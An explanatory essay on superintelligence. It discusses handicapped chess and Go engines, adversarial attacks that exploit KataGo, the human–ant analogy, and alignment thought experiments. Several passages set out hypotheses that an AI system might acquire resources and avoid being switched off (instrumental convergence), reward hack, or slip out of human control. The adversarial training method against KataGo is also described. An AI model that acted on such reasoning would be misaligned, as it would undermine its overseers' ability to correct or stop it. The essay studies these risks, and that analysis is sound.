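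Greater skill helps only where there is room for better play, and noughts and crosses leaves none against a person who knows the basic strategy. This holds only if everyone keeps to the game. In Arbital's example, a machine clever enough to get onto the internet might pay a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player.

Many situations are more complex than noughts and crosses but simpler than the real world. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player describes beating a strong chess program that had started without its bishops and knights. The player won after several failed attempts, mainly by exchanging pieces. Once the program had only a few possible moves left, the player could check each of them for danger, which wouldn't have worked with a full board.

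Engineering, medicine and persuasion look much more like the full board. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing people in the eleventh century a drawing of an air conditioner. They wanted cooler houses and could have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but they couldn't have recognised the drawing as a better plan because they lacked the physics that explains it. There are very likely still improvements that we would fail to recognise for the same reason.

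### Giving away a queen

People arguing about superintelligence most often dispute the condition about resources. A new AI system would own no land, command no army and depend on people for electricity. That handicap might cancel any advantage in intelligence. Chess players have been testing something similar by making a very strong program start with fewer pieces.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes one such contest in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The program, Leela, started without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight three, this put Leela six pawns behind. A strong human player that far behind another would normally resign. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who came out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games, in which each player had about three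 minutes for the whole game.

In the first 300 games, mostly against international masters (the rank below grandmaster), Leela scored over 86%. By the rating formula, it played more than 300 points above their level even without its queen. Kaufman then gave players an extra second per move. Several more days passed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, claimed the prize by winning 20 points to 14. The next best result was Felix Xie's 25 to 32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

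Leela often steered toward blocked positions where its opponent couldn't see how to make progress without giving back some material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which helps explain why one extra second per move mattered so much. Three minutes spread over 70 moves is about 2.6 seconds per move, so the extra second gave players nearly 40% more time to think. Kaufman is sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with each additional minute.

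Skill can make up for an even larger deficit in a faster game. In the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman reports on bullet games, which are quicker than blitz, where Leela gives up its queen and gets nothing in return. The best score anyone had managed against it over at least ten games was almost 35%.

When the human has plenty of time, a much smaller handicap can be enough. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by two games to one. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026), omits the terms of the match. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that two stones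 are worth about 17 points and that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second he used a long opening sequence to fill the board early, so that KataGo had less space to catch up, and he won by four and a half points.

The newspaper's account also gives an example of Vingean reasoning in a real match. When a program starts a fight, or ignores a group of its own stones that looks to be in danger, its human opponent can be almost certain that the program has an answer. Top players therefore avoid fights with the program and try to hold on to their lead.

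A large enough head start, with enough time to use it, lets a weaker player beat a smarter one. This supports the view that society could contain a superintelligence by keeping control of the important resources. But the time limits favored the human in the match that the human won. A superintelligence running on fast computers would probably think much faster than the people trying to stop it, so the contest would be more like bullet chess, where players have very little time. A chess program also can't recruit its opponent's pieces, whereas an AI system in the real world can earn money, hire people and make allies, and so could overcome an initial disadvantage.

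### The hole in KataGo

A weakness in KataGo, which learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, is the best evidence against assuming that a superhuman system is competent everywhere. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how that copy's neural network would respond to any position.

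Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without any search through future moves, by luring it into passing too early. The game then ended while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures all of it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

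The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

No list of ratings can describe these results. The adversary scored 97% against KataGo, so by the Elo formula it should be rated about 600 points higher. But amateurs beat the adversary, and they are far below the best professionals, who are far below KataGo. A spectator who knew every rating would have bet on KataGo against the adversary and lost nearly every time.

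People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time on a public server, with no computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs. The ring is easy to understand once pointed out, and even a novice can learn to defend against it.

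This is a problem for the advice to treat a strong player's surprising moves as bad news. A human opponent who saw KataGo ignoring its ring would have concluded that the ring must be safe. Almost everyone reasoned that way about KataGo. It had been public since 2019 and professionals studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program, using a slightly different ring.

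Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. The first was extra training by KataGo's developers, who had by then given it more than twice as much practice with rings. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, the newest in the study, even when KataGo looked at 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary had beaten the December 2023 version with a different strategy, which led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against each new adversary and then training another adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the last one. For the third, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing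 the weakness. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

The defences meant that attacks needed more computing power. One attack won 81% of games against the program from the arms race, but only 4% when that program searched eight times as many positions. Defending against any attack that stays the same also took little computing power. But none of the defended programs was as hard to fool as a person.

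How far this applies to superintelligence depends on how closely it would resemble KataGo. Sceptics can fairly say that a system might outperform people on average and still have weaknesses that an ordinary person could exploit, so nobody should assume it has none. By definition a superintelligence would have few such weaknesses, but people will have to deal with real systems, which may not meet the definition. However, KataGo had no way to counter the attacks, because the researchers could play it as often as they liked and it learned nothing between games. It would be unwise to count on practising against a superintelligence in the same way, or on finding its weakness before facing it when the stakes are high.

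### Predicting means without knowing ends

So far, the observer has known the agent's goal. With a future AI system, the observer may not know the goal, and then can't work backwards from it. But if instrumental convergence holds, meaning that agents with very different goals seek similar means, the observer can still predict something about how the agent will pursue its goal.

Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine. Engineers who found it would not know its purpose, but they might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity and metal pipes as built to keep their shape. From those parts, they could infer that an intelligent designer had made the machine to do something. Arbital concludes that people may be more certain of a smart agent's strategies than of its goals.

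The same reasoning applies to driving. A passenger who has no idea where a stranger is driving can predict that, on a long enough journey, the driver will stop for fuel and try to avoid having the car towed, because both help in reaching nearly any distant place. By this argument, an AI system with any large, long-term goal would have reason to acquire computing power and money and to avoid being switched off, even if it hated no one and had no instinct for survival.

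Some accounts overstate this prediction. Getting or keeping a useful resource can have drawbacks, so a strong agent will sometimes do without it, as a grandmaster does when sacrificing a queen. Small goals also give an agent less reason to gather resources or take extreme measures. A driver going to the corner shop doesn't stop for fuel, and people who need money for a haircut don't generally rob a bank. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect some tendency to seek resources and stay in operation. The strength of that tendency, and whether it would bring the system into conflict with people, depend on the system's goals and other values.

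The main objection is that this argument assumes an agent with a stable goal, which AI systems that learn from data may not have. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Developers of modern systems instead reward good results and adjust a neural network until it produces more of them, which doesn't guarantee that the network ends up with a goal. It may instead learn many habits that look like the pursuit of a goal in familiar situations but fail in others. For example, KataGo's developers trained it to win at Go, yet in an unfamiliar position its network would pass and lose. If a system pursues different goals depending on how a request is worded, there is no single goal from which to predict the intermediate steps it will take.

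The usual reply is that the prediction only requires the system to keep working towards a result for as long as the task lasts, not to have a permanent goal or anything like human desire. Anyone who gives a system a project lasting several months wants it to find another way when the first one fails, and to keep working on the same project until the end. A system that can't do this isn't much use for long projects, and it is hard to see how it could be a superintelligence. For a system that can, having access to computers and not being switched off halfway are useful, at least until the project is finished.

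That reply seems right, but it supports less than some people conclude from it. A system that needs to keep running until Friday has a reason to avoid being switched off on Wednesday, but it doesn't yet have a reason to make itself permanently impossible to switch off. It would have that reason only if it carried some aim over from one task to the next, or had a task with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible. The theory can't settle whether training produces aims of that kind, because that depends on how particular systems turn out.

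The objection that an AI system has no stable goal, and therefore won't seek power, also removes the best reason to expect the system to do what its makers want. The passenger was sure of reaching the airport only because the driver steadily intended to go there.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* uses a thermostat to show how an outsider can detect such steadiness. The heating goes on and off at unpredictable times, because the weather changes and people come and go, but the room stays at 20°C. When the result stays the same while the actions change with the circumstances, something is steering toward that result. A non-expert can likewise ask whether an AI system that meets a new obstacle stops, goes off course, or finds another route to the same result. The answer holds only for the kinds of obstacle that someone has tried. KataGo, for example, kept winning for about three years, until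 the adversary beat it by leading it to form a ring of stones.

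## What does the comparison of humans and ants show?

Far fewer people will study Go programs before forming a view of superintelligence than will hear that it would be to humans what humans are to ants. People don't need technical training to understand this comparison or to check whether it supports the conclusions drawn from it.

### Hawking's anthill, Harris's building site and Urban's staircase

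The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of the comparison in 2015, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit. In the answer, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, he wrote that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence", and that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't have to hate ants to flood an anthill. He used the same passage in his last book, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). He used the ants only to explain how a powerful agent could do great harm without meaning to. To describe the size of the gap in intelligence, he used snails. Quartz's *Stephen Hawking* quotes him as warning that machines might exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

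In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016, transcribed by Digitalcast), the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris said that people step over ants on the pavement, but when ants get in the way of a new building "we annihilate them without a qualm". He worried that even the slightest difference between a superintelligence's goals and ours could destroy us.

In a 2015 post on his blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban used ants to argue that people couldn't understand a superintelligence. He drew intelligence as a staircase, with ants near the bottom, chimpanzees higher up and humans just above them. A machine two steps above us would be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. A machine near the top would be as far ahead of us as we are of ants, and could spend years failing to teach us the simplest part of what it knew. He concluded that "there is no way to know what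 ASI [artificial superintelligence] will do". However, a few paragraphs later he made a substantial prediction about ASI, that it would probably either end the human species or make it immortal.

These speakers and their followers use ants to support five different claims: that the gap would be vast, that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us, that we couldn't understand it, that we couldn't bargain with it, and that we couldn't control it. Hawking's point about indifference would stand even if the other four claims were false. We can be indifferent to someone we understand perfectly well, and a person can bargain with a company they can't control.

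### How to test a comparison

The philosopher Mary Hesse developed a way to check arguments of this kind in the 1960s. Her method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, begins with a table that has one column for the familiar case and one for the unfamiliar case. The rows list the features that the two cases share, the features on which they differ, and the features of the familiar case that nobody has been able to check in the unfamiliar one. The argument's conclusion comes from this last group.

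In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might have life. Like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But the Moon also orbits the Sun and turns on an axis, and it is lifeless. The features Reid listed do little to produce life. Hesse therefore required that, in the familiar case, the shared features be causally connected to the feature in the conclusion, and that the two cases not differ in anything essential to that connection.

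Her rule is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve resemblances between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Since metal points attract electricity, he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve resemblances and attraction to metal points, but his guess was reasonable, and correct. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, the philosopher Paul Bartha later objected that Hesse and the usual textbook advice both rely too heavily on resemblances between the two cases. His own method gives more weight to how features are connected within the familiar case.

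A layperson can test the comparison by asking why the claim is true of ants and whether the same reason would apply to us. Like ants, people would face something far more capable, whose projects might need the space and materials they live on. But ants didn't build humans, have no language to question us in, and left no writings that taught us how to think. Nobody knows how large the gap between a superintelligence and people would be, what the superintelligence would want, or how long it would need human help.

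### Is the gap that large?

The comparison of humans and ants doesn't show how far above us a superintelligence would be, because people who make it have already assumed the size of the gap. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is as far above us as we are above an ant. He suggests that the limit might be only slightly above us, or that we might already have reached it.

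In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding tries to measure the room for improvement in chess. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever reached is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. By these figures, the best human player is about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below a perfect player. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating Kasparov. If other skills are like chess, the best people are already fairly close to the highest possible level.

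But ratings probably understate the gap at the top, because nobody can do better than win and good players draw many of their games. Leela, for example, played without its queen and still easily outscored strong masters in fast games. A player who can do that is further ahead than a 700-point gap suggests, at least when time is short. Chess also has a fixed board and rules, and it isn't clear what would count as perfect play in medicine or engineering.

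Kelly's more basic objection is that there is no staircase. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Every living species has also been evolving for equally long, so people aren't at the top of an evolutionary ladder. Kelly expects AI systems to think in many new ways, some far better than ours, but he doesn't expect any single system to outdo us at everything. He points out that engineers have had two centuries to build machines that run, lift and cut better than people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

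Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of this argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. To give a system a single score, someone would have to list all the types of goal and environment and decide how much each should count. Two people could do this equally sensibly and get very different scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that hardly any human would make. They think such a system is much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything.

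If they are right, Urban's staircase is a bad picture, and nobody can work out what a machine "two steps up" would do. Urban also argues that a machine could go from the chimp's step to ours in years and then climb further steps in hours, but there would be no steps by which to measure that progress. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would still outperform humans on almost any weighting of the tasks. Kelly replies that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general mind will perform worse than specialised ones. That may be true of a mind working alone, but a general system can use specialised tools, as an accountant uses a calculator.

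The comparison with ants makes the objection less reassuring, because people can destroy an anthill without being better than ants at everything. An ant can follow a scent trail we can't detect, and a colony can clean out a crack too narrow for a human hand. People can still flood the anthill because they are better at the few things that decide the outcome, such as planning, cooperating in large numbers and building machines. A strange intelligence with odd gaps in its abilities could be dangerous in the same way if it were strong in the areas that matter.

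### Harm without hatred

Hawking's use of the ant comparison is the most defensible. Engineers who flood an anthill when they build a dam harm the ants without hating them. That one example is enough to refute many people's assumption that a machine would have to hate us before it would hurt us, as robots do in films. Unlike humans, ants can't talk and didn't create the thing that threatens them, but those differences don't affect this point.

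The comparison is much weaker as a reason to expect indifference, because people's intelligence isn't why they ignore the interests of ants. Rats are far cleverer than ants, yet people poison them in large numbers while spending a great deal to save species of butterfly. How much people care about an animal depends on what it looks like, whether it bites, whether their parents kept one, and many other accidents of human psychology. Greater intelligence gives people the power to harm ants but doesn't determine how they want to use it.

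Humans can also influence a superintelligence while building it, whereas ants had no part in designing us. If ants had designed the human brain, they could have made us find ants as lovable as puppies and feel pain whenever we hurt one. We might still destroy an anthill in an emergency, but ants would have much less to fear from us. AI developers are in something like that position, because they choose how to train their systems and can test the results, though they don't fully control what the systems learn. Whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to us therefore depends on how well training works, and the comparison with ants provides no evidence about that.

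The way we treat ants gives little support to Harris's claim that the slightest difference in goals could destroy us. Human goals have almost nothing in common with those of ants, yet people have never tried to kill them all. We destroy the colonies that are in our way and ignore the rest. This may be poor comfort, since a superintelligence could destroy a city to make room for a power station, just as we flood anthills when we build a dam. A superintelligence might also want far more of the Earth's surface than we do, but that claim about its goals and the size of its projects would need separate evidence.

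### Could ants tell us what they want?

Urban bases his claim that we couldn't understand a superintelligence more on chimps than on ants. He writes that a chimp can get used to seeing a skyscraper but will never realise that people built it. In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reports, he asked the audience to imagine explaining the building work to a chimp.

Vinding replies that chimps fail because they have no symbolic language and don't build on the inventions of earlier generations, limits that don't apply to us. Humans went from having neither ability to having both, which Vinding calls a step from zero to one that can't happen a second time. Physics, for example, can become more accurate, but it can't be started from nothing again. He quotes Robin Hanson, who argued that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can understand a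 good deal about many kinds of mind, including more capable ones. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that we can already calculate limits on a computer the size of a solar system from the speed of light and the energy of its star.

This is a good use of Hesse's test, and it removes most of the support that chimps gave to Urban's conclusion, but it doesn't prove the opposite. Humans can take the step to language only once, but there may be other steps of the same size that we haven't noticed, just as a chimp doesn't know that it lacks physics. Vinding also points out that much of the leap happened because culture accumulated between early and modern humans, whose brains were roughly the same. He takes this as a reason to doubt that one improved machine would suddenly race ahead by itself. But an AI system, unlike early humans, can start by learning from nearly everything people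 have written.

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, makes the most detailed use of ants. Conitzer assumes that the gap is real and asks what we could do about it. His subject is alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want. He imagines that ants had somehow got humans to serve them, though he grants that ants could never have managed it, and asks what success would look like when the servant has options that the master can't conceive of. Since no human can give an example of an idea that humans can't have, he writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

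In the opening memoir, the humans do exactly what an ant would ask for. They build bridges for the colony and spear any anteater that comes near it. When ants start dying in large numbers of an unknown disease, the humans keep building bridges, because nobody gave them a reason to study disease. An AI system that only performs the tasks we think of may likewise fail to do what would help us most.

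The next humans have more freedom and feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They cover the land with anteater farms, release the anteaters beside ant colonies and spear them immediately or soon after, so some ants get eaten. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where a system gets its reward in a way its designers didn't want. In many of their examples, anyone could have foreseen the problem, but the ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm and wouldn't understand one if they saw it. Conitzer thinks we too might never find out what had gone wrong.

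Three of the memoirs describe humans under restrictions meant to prevent such surprises, and in each of them a fungus kills the ants:

- Some humans study the world in their spare time and identify the fungus, but their work for the ants stays the same as before. Fewer ants means fewer bridges to build, so they get more time for study.
- Others may only give information, like an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. They manage to tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease.
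- A third group may act on its own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer sick ants away from the colony. An antifungal drug is too strange for an ant to understand, so the rules forbid it.

In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change what ants value. They fill Mars and then other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting anthills on Earth. The ants are safe, but they can never live anywhere else, because an anthill adapted to another planet would not count as a proper anthill.

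The last group of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after much disagreement, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a right answer. An ant that could understand relativity would be so different from real ants that its wishes might be no guide to theirs.

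Some of these failures depend on a limitation of ants that people don't share. A patient who knows no chemistry can still ask for whatever will cure an infection, because people, unlike ants, have the idea of a medicine they don't understand and of an expert who does. People can also see in advance that a rule forbidding every action they can't understand would be foolish. It would be much harder to write a rule that allows the drug but forbids the farm. The council's problem depends least on anything particular to ants, because people already disagree about what someone would want if they knew much more.

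Conitzer doesn't conclude that alignment research is a waste of time. He suspects that many researchers have a smaller gap in mind than the one between ants and people, and he considers five reasons why they might:

- There may not be much further to go. A superintelligence might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, so that people could still follow its reasoning with effort. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, since humans appeared so recently, and he notes that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics.
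- The danger may come from AI with special abilities. A system might design an organism that kills everyone, yet be too limited in other ways to keep itself running for a year. He thinks this more realistic, and it could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.
- AI may only imitate people, with little understanding, but do it well and fast enough to be a threat. He imagines such a system falling short of real conceptual breakthroughs, which is harder to believe of AI after the mathematical proofs of 2026.
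- A system that isn't superintelligent may be able to build one that is. Researchers would then want to stop it, or to get its help in making the decision responsibly, though it might know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence.
- A superintelligence may know everything about the brain without knowing what it is like to be human, in the way that a colour scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room doesn't know what red looks like. People would then have something to teach it.

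Researchers also have a practical reason to work on today's systems, because they can run experiments on them but not on a superintelligence. Conitzer worries that the methods that are easiest to test now are the least likely to work across a very large gap in intelligence. A non-expert who hears that a company has made progress on alignment can ask, as he does, which kind of AI the method is for.

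### Why we don't trade with ants

Some people hope that a superintelligence would find trading with us worthwhile. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) takes this reply literally and asks why we don't.

Ants could do useful work for humans. They could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, find leaks behind walls, drive other insects off crops, or leave our kitchens when asked. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria collects less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. So even if the ants demanded $5 a day, they could keep the floor clean for less than a human cleaner would charge.

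Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want, and they couldn't remember a promise long enough to keep it. AI systems can already talk to us, and they wouldn't need to share all their ideas with us to make a deal. A deal with ants would only require a message as simple as "Leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden." Some monkeys in Bali have learned to steal tourists' belongings and return them for food.

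By Hesse's test, this seriously weakens the usual answer, because ants can't bargain without being able to communicate, and people can communicate. But Grace's critics found other reasons to doubt that trade would protect us. People can communicate with dogs fairly well, and we don't trade with them as equals. We own them, and over thousands of years we have bred them to want what we want. A dog that stars in a film may earn its trainer a fortune but receive little more than food itself. A stronger party that can talk to a weaker one can also threaten to kill it unless it obeys, which isn't the kind of trade people were hoping for.

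A more serious problem is that people might become too expensive. Economists have long known that someone who is better at every task can still gain from trade. If an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour by designing computer chips, it gains by paying a person $20 to clean the building, even if it could do the cleaning faster itself. But if a robot can do the same cleaning for $1, nobody will pay the person more than $1, and that may not buy enough food to live on. Trade would still be possible in theory while people starved. The AI system might also want farmland for something else, and then people's safety would depend on whether the system respected property rights.

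Grace accepts part of this. She writes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI systems will probably eventually do everything that people do. She thinks we may keep some niche uses for a while, and that we shouldn't assume AI will become powerful and stop needing us at the same moment. That seems right, and the timing matters because people who are still useful can bargain for guarantees that will outlast their usefulness, if such guarantees are possible.

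### Who controls whom

Ants have never controlled humans, so the comparison with ants can't show how humans might lose control of AI. We start with full control, since we decide whether to build an AI system, how to train it, which computers it runs on and whether to leave it switched on. We can also copy it and test the copies thousands of times. These differences are essential to who would win a struggle.

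People's advantages over an AI system may not last. A company that wants the full benefit of a very capable system has reason to give it money, access to factories and less supervision. With enough of these, having built the system would no longer give people much power over it. Kelly's essay gives a reason to expect this to take time. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve hard problems. Curing a disease or building a working fusion reactor, he argues, takes long series of experiments in the real world. A superintelligence would probably need fewer experiments than we do, but it would still have to wait for the results.

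Gorillas are a better comparison than ants for the loss of control. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, and the two species have a fairly recent common ancestor. Yet the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what people decide about forests and hunting, so a species can lose control of its future without a gap as large as the one between people and ants. Many people care about gorillas because they resemble us, but this has helped gorillas only somewhat. Gorillas didn't design us or choose when we should appear, however, so they too are a poor guide to what the designers of a more powerful species could achieve.

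States and large companies fit better in this respect. People build them, and they can do things that no individual can, such as putting a satellite into orbit. They have goals that no single member chose, and they sometimes do terrible harm. Still, the comparison is hopeful, because people can negotiate with them, vote, strike, sue and read their rules. It may be too hopeful. Companies make decisions at roughly human speed, and every state and company has to act through people, who can refuse, leak documents or resign. A superintelligence that could run its own computers and factories would not depend on people in this way.

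| Stronger and weaker side | Did the weaker side build the stronger? | Can the two sides talk? | Does the stronger side need the weaker to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and ants | No | No | No |
| People and gorillas or chimps | No | Barely | No |
| States or companies and individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence and people | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not about everything | At first |

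None of the comparisons matches the last row. Someone who chooses the ant comparison will tend to feel hopeless, and someone who chooses the company comparison will tend to think that good laws are enough, even if both know the same facts about AI. When an expert offers a comparison, a layperson can try the others and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### From possible to probable

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people who call a conclusion plausible may mean that it deserves investigation, or they may be giving it a probability. A comparison is often enough to show that a conclusion deserves investigation. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and guessed that it might also relieve pain. The curled tails were a good reason to test the compound, but it took tests on rats, rabbits,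 dogs and finally people to show that it did relieve pain. Doctors know the drug as meperidine.

No formula turns a list of resemblances into a probability. Counting the shared features and subtracting the differences doesn't work, because some resemblances are irrelevant. For example, swans of the same colour are related to one another by the same logical rules as lines of the same length, but this gives no reason to expect lines to behave like swans.

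People would be about equally likely to flood anthills whether superintelligence was going to be deadly or harmless, so by Bayes' rule, the fact that they do it barely changes the odds that superintelligence will be deadly. Humanity also offers only limited evidence of how powerful minds behave towards weaker ones, because it is a single species and its record includes both pest control and nature reserves.

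The comparison with ants can still change a person's estimate by raising a possibility they had left out. Suppose someone believes that AI could be disastrous only if it came to hate us, and puts the probability of that at 1%. Hawking's anthill example introduces another route, in which a system has the wrong goals, gains enough power to pursue them, and isn't stopped in time. If they put the probability of wrong goals at 20%, and of each of the two later steps at 50% given the steps before it, this route adds 5 percentage points and raises their total to 6%. If they put the probability of wrong goals at 2%, it adds only 0.5 points. To choose between 20% and 2%, they would need to know how AI systems turn out after training and how carefully companies and governments watch them.

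## Could people understand what a far more capable system has found?

Watching an AI system closely helps only if people can understand what it does. If a superintelligence discovered a cure for a disease or a weakness in a country's defences, people might be able to follow its reasoning with enough effort, or they might never be able to. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Colin McGinn disagree about whether some things are beyond human understanding.

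### Two views of the limits of the mind

Deutsch holds that humans can in principle understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and the right tools. He draws on the theory of computing, in which a simple machine with enough memory can run any program that a more powerful one can, only more slowly. He thinks people became universal in a similar way when they gained the ability to invent explanations. A superintelligence could think faster than we do and hold more in memory, but we could make up for both with computers.

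McGinn holds that human minds are cognitively closed to some concepts, meaning that none of our ways of forming concepts could lead to them. A monkey cannot grasp what an electron is, and McGinn expects our minds to have similar gaps because they also evolved. His main example is consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection and our brains by observation. He argues that neither method can lead us to the property of the brain that explains experience, though a different kind of mind might find that property obvious.

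People who debate superintelligence online often defend something close to Deutsch's view. They grant that some ideas are too big to hold in mind at once, but point out that pen, paper and computers overcome the limits of working memory. For example, most people can multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper, though hardly anyone can do it in their head.

The usual reply is that understanding something may be possible in principle but take longer than a lifetime. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day with no days off, would take about 16 years. At a minute a line, it would take 97 years. Paper also stores only the steps that somebody has already thought of. And if minds divide sharply into those that can understand everything and those that can't, it isn't clear that every human is in the first group. Plenty of people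 never get comfortable with algebra despite years of lessons, and being able to learn it in a thousand more years wouldn't help them.

Neither view is easy to refute. When people fail to understand something, Deutsch can say they need more time, while a concept we could never understand would look to us like a hard problem nobody has solved yet. But people can measure how much work it takes to understand what machines have already found.

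### Teaching grandmasters to think like AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the program's neural network had developed counterparts to many human chess concepts. This is mildly encouraging for Deutsch's side, because the system arrived at ideas we could recognise without ever seeing a human game.

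In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people wouldn't recognise. AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

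They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Many were probably familiar ideas, or ones that applied to a single position, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games accounted for them too well, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

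The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried about four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
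| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which drew a black pawn forward, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice a queen a few moves later, even though the detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". On puzzles that used this concept, the same player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

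With only four players, the study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. They also acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. There was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, which makes that harder to rule out. On the other hand, the scoring may have been too strict, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

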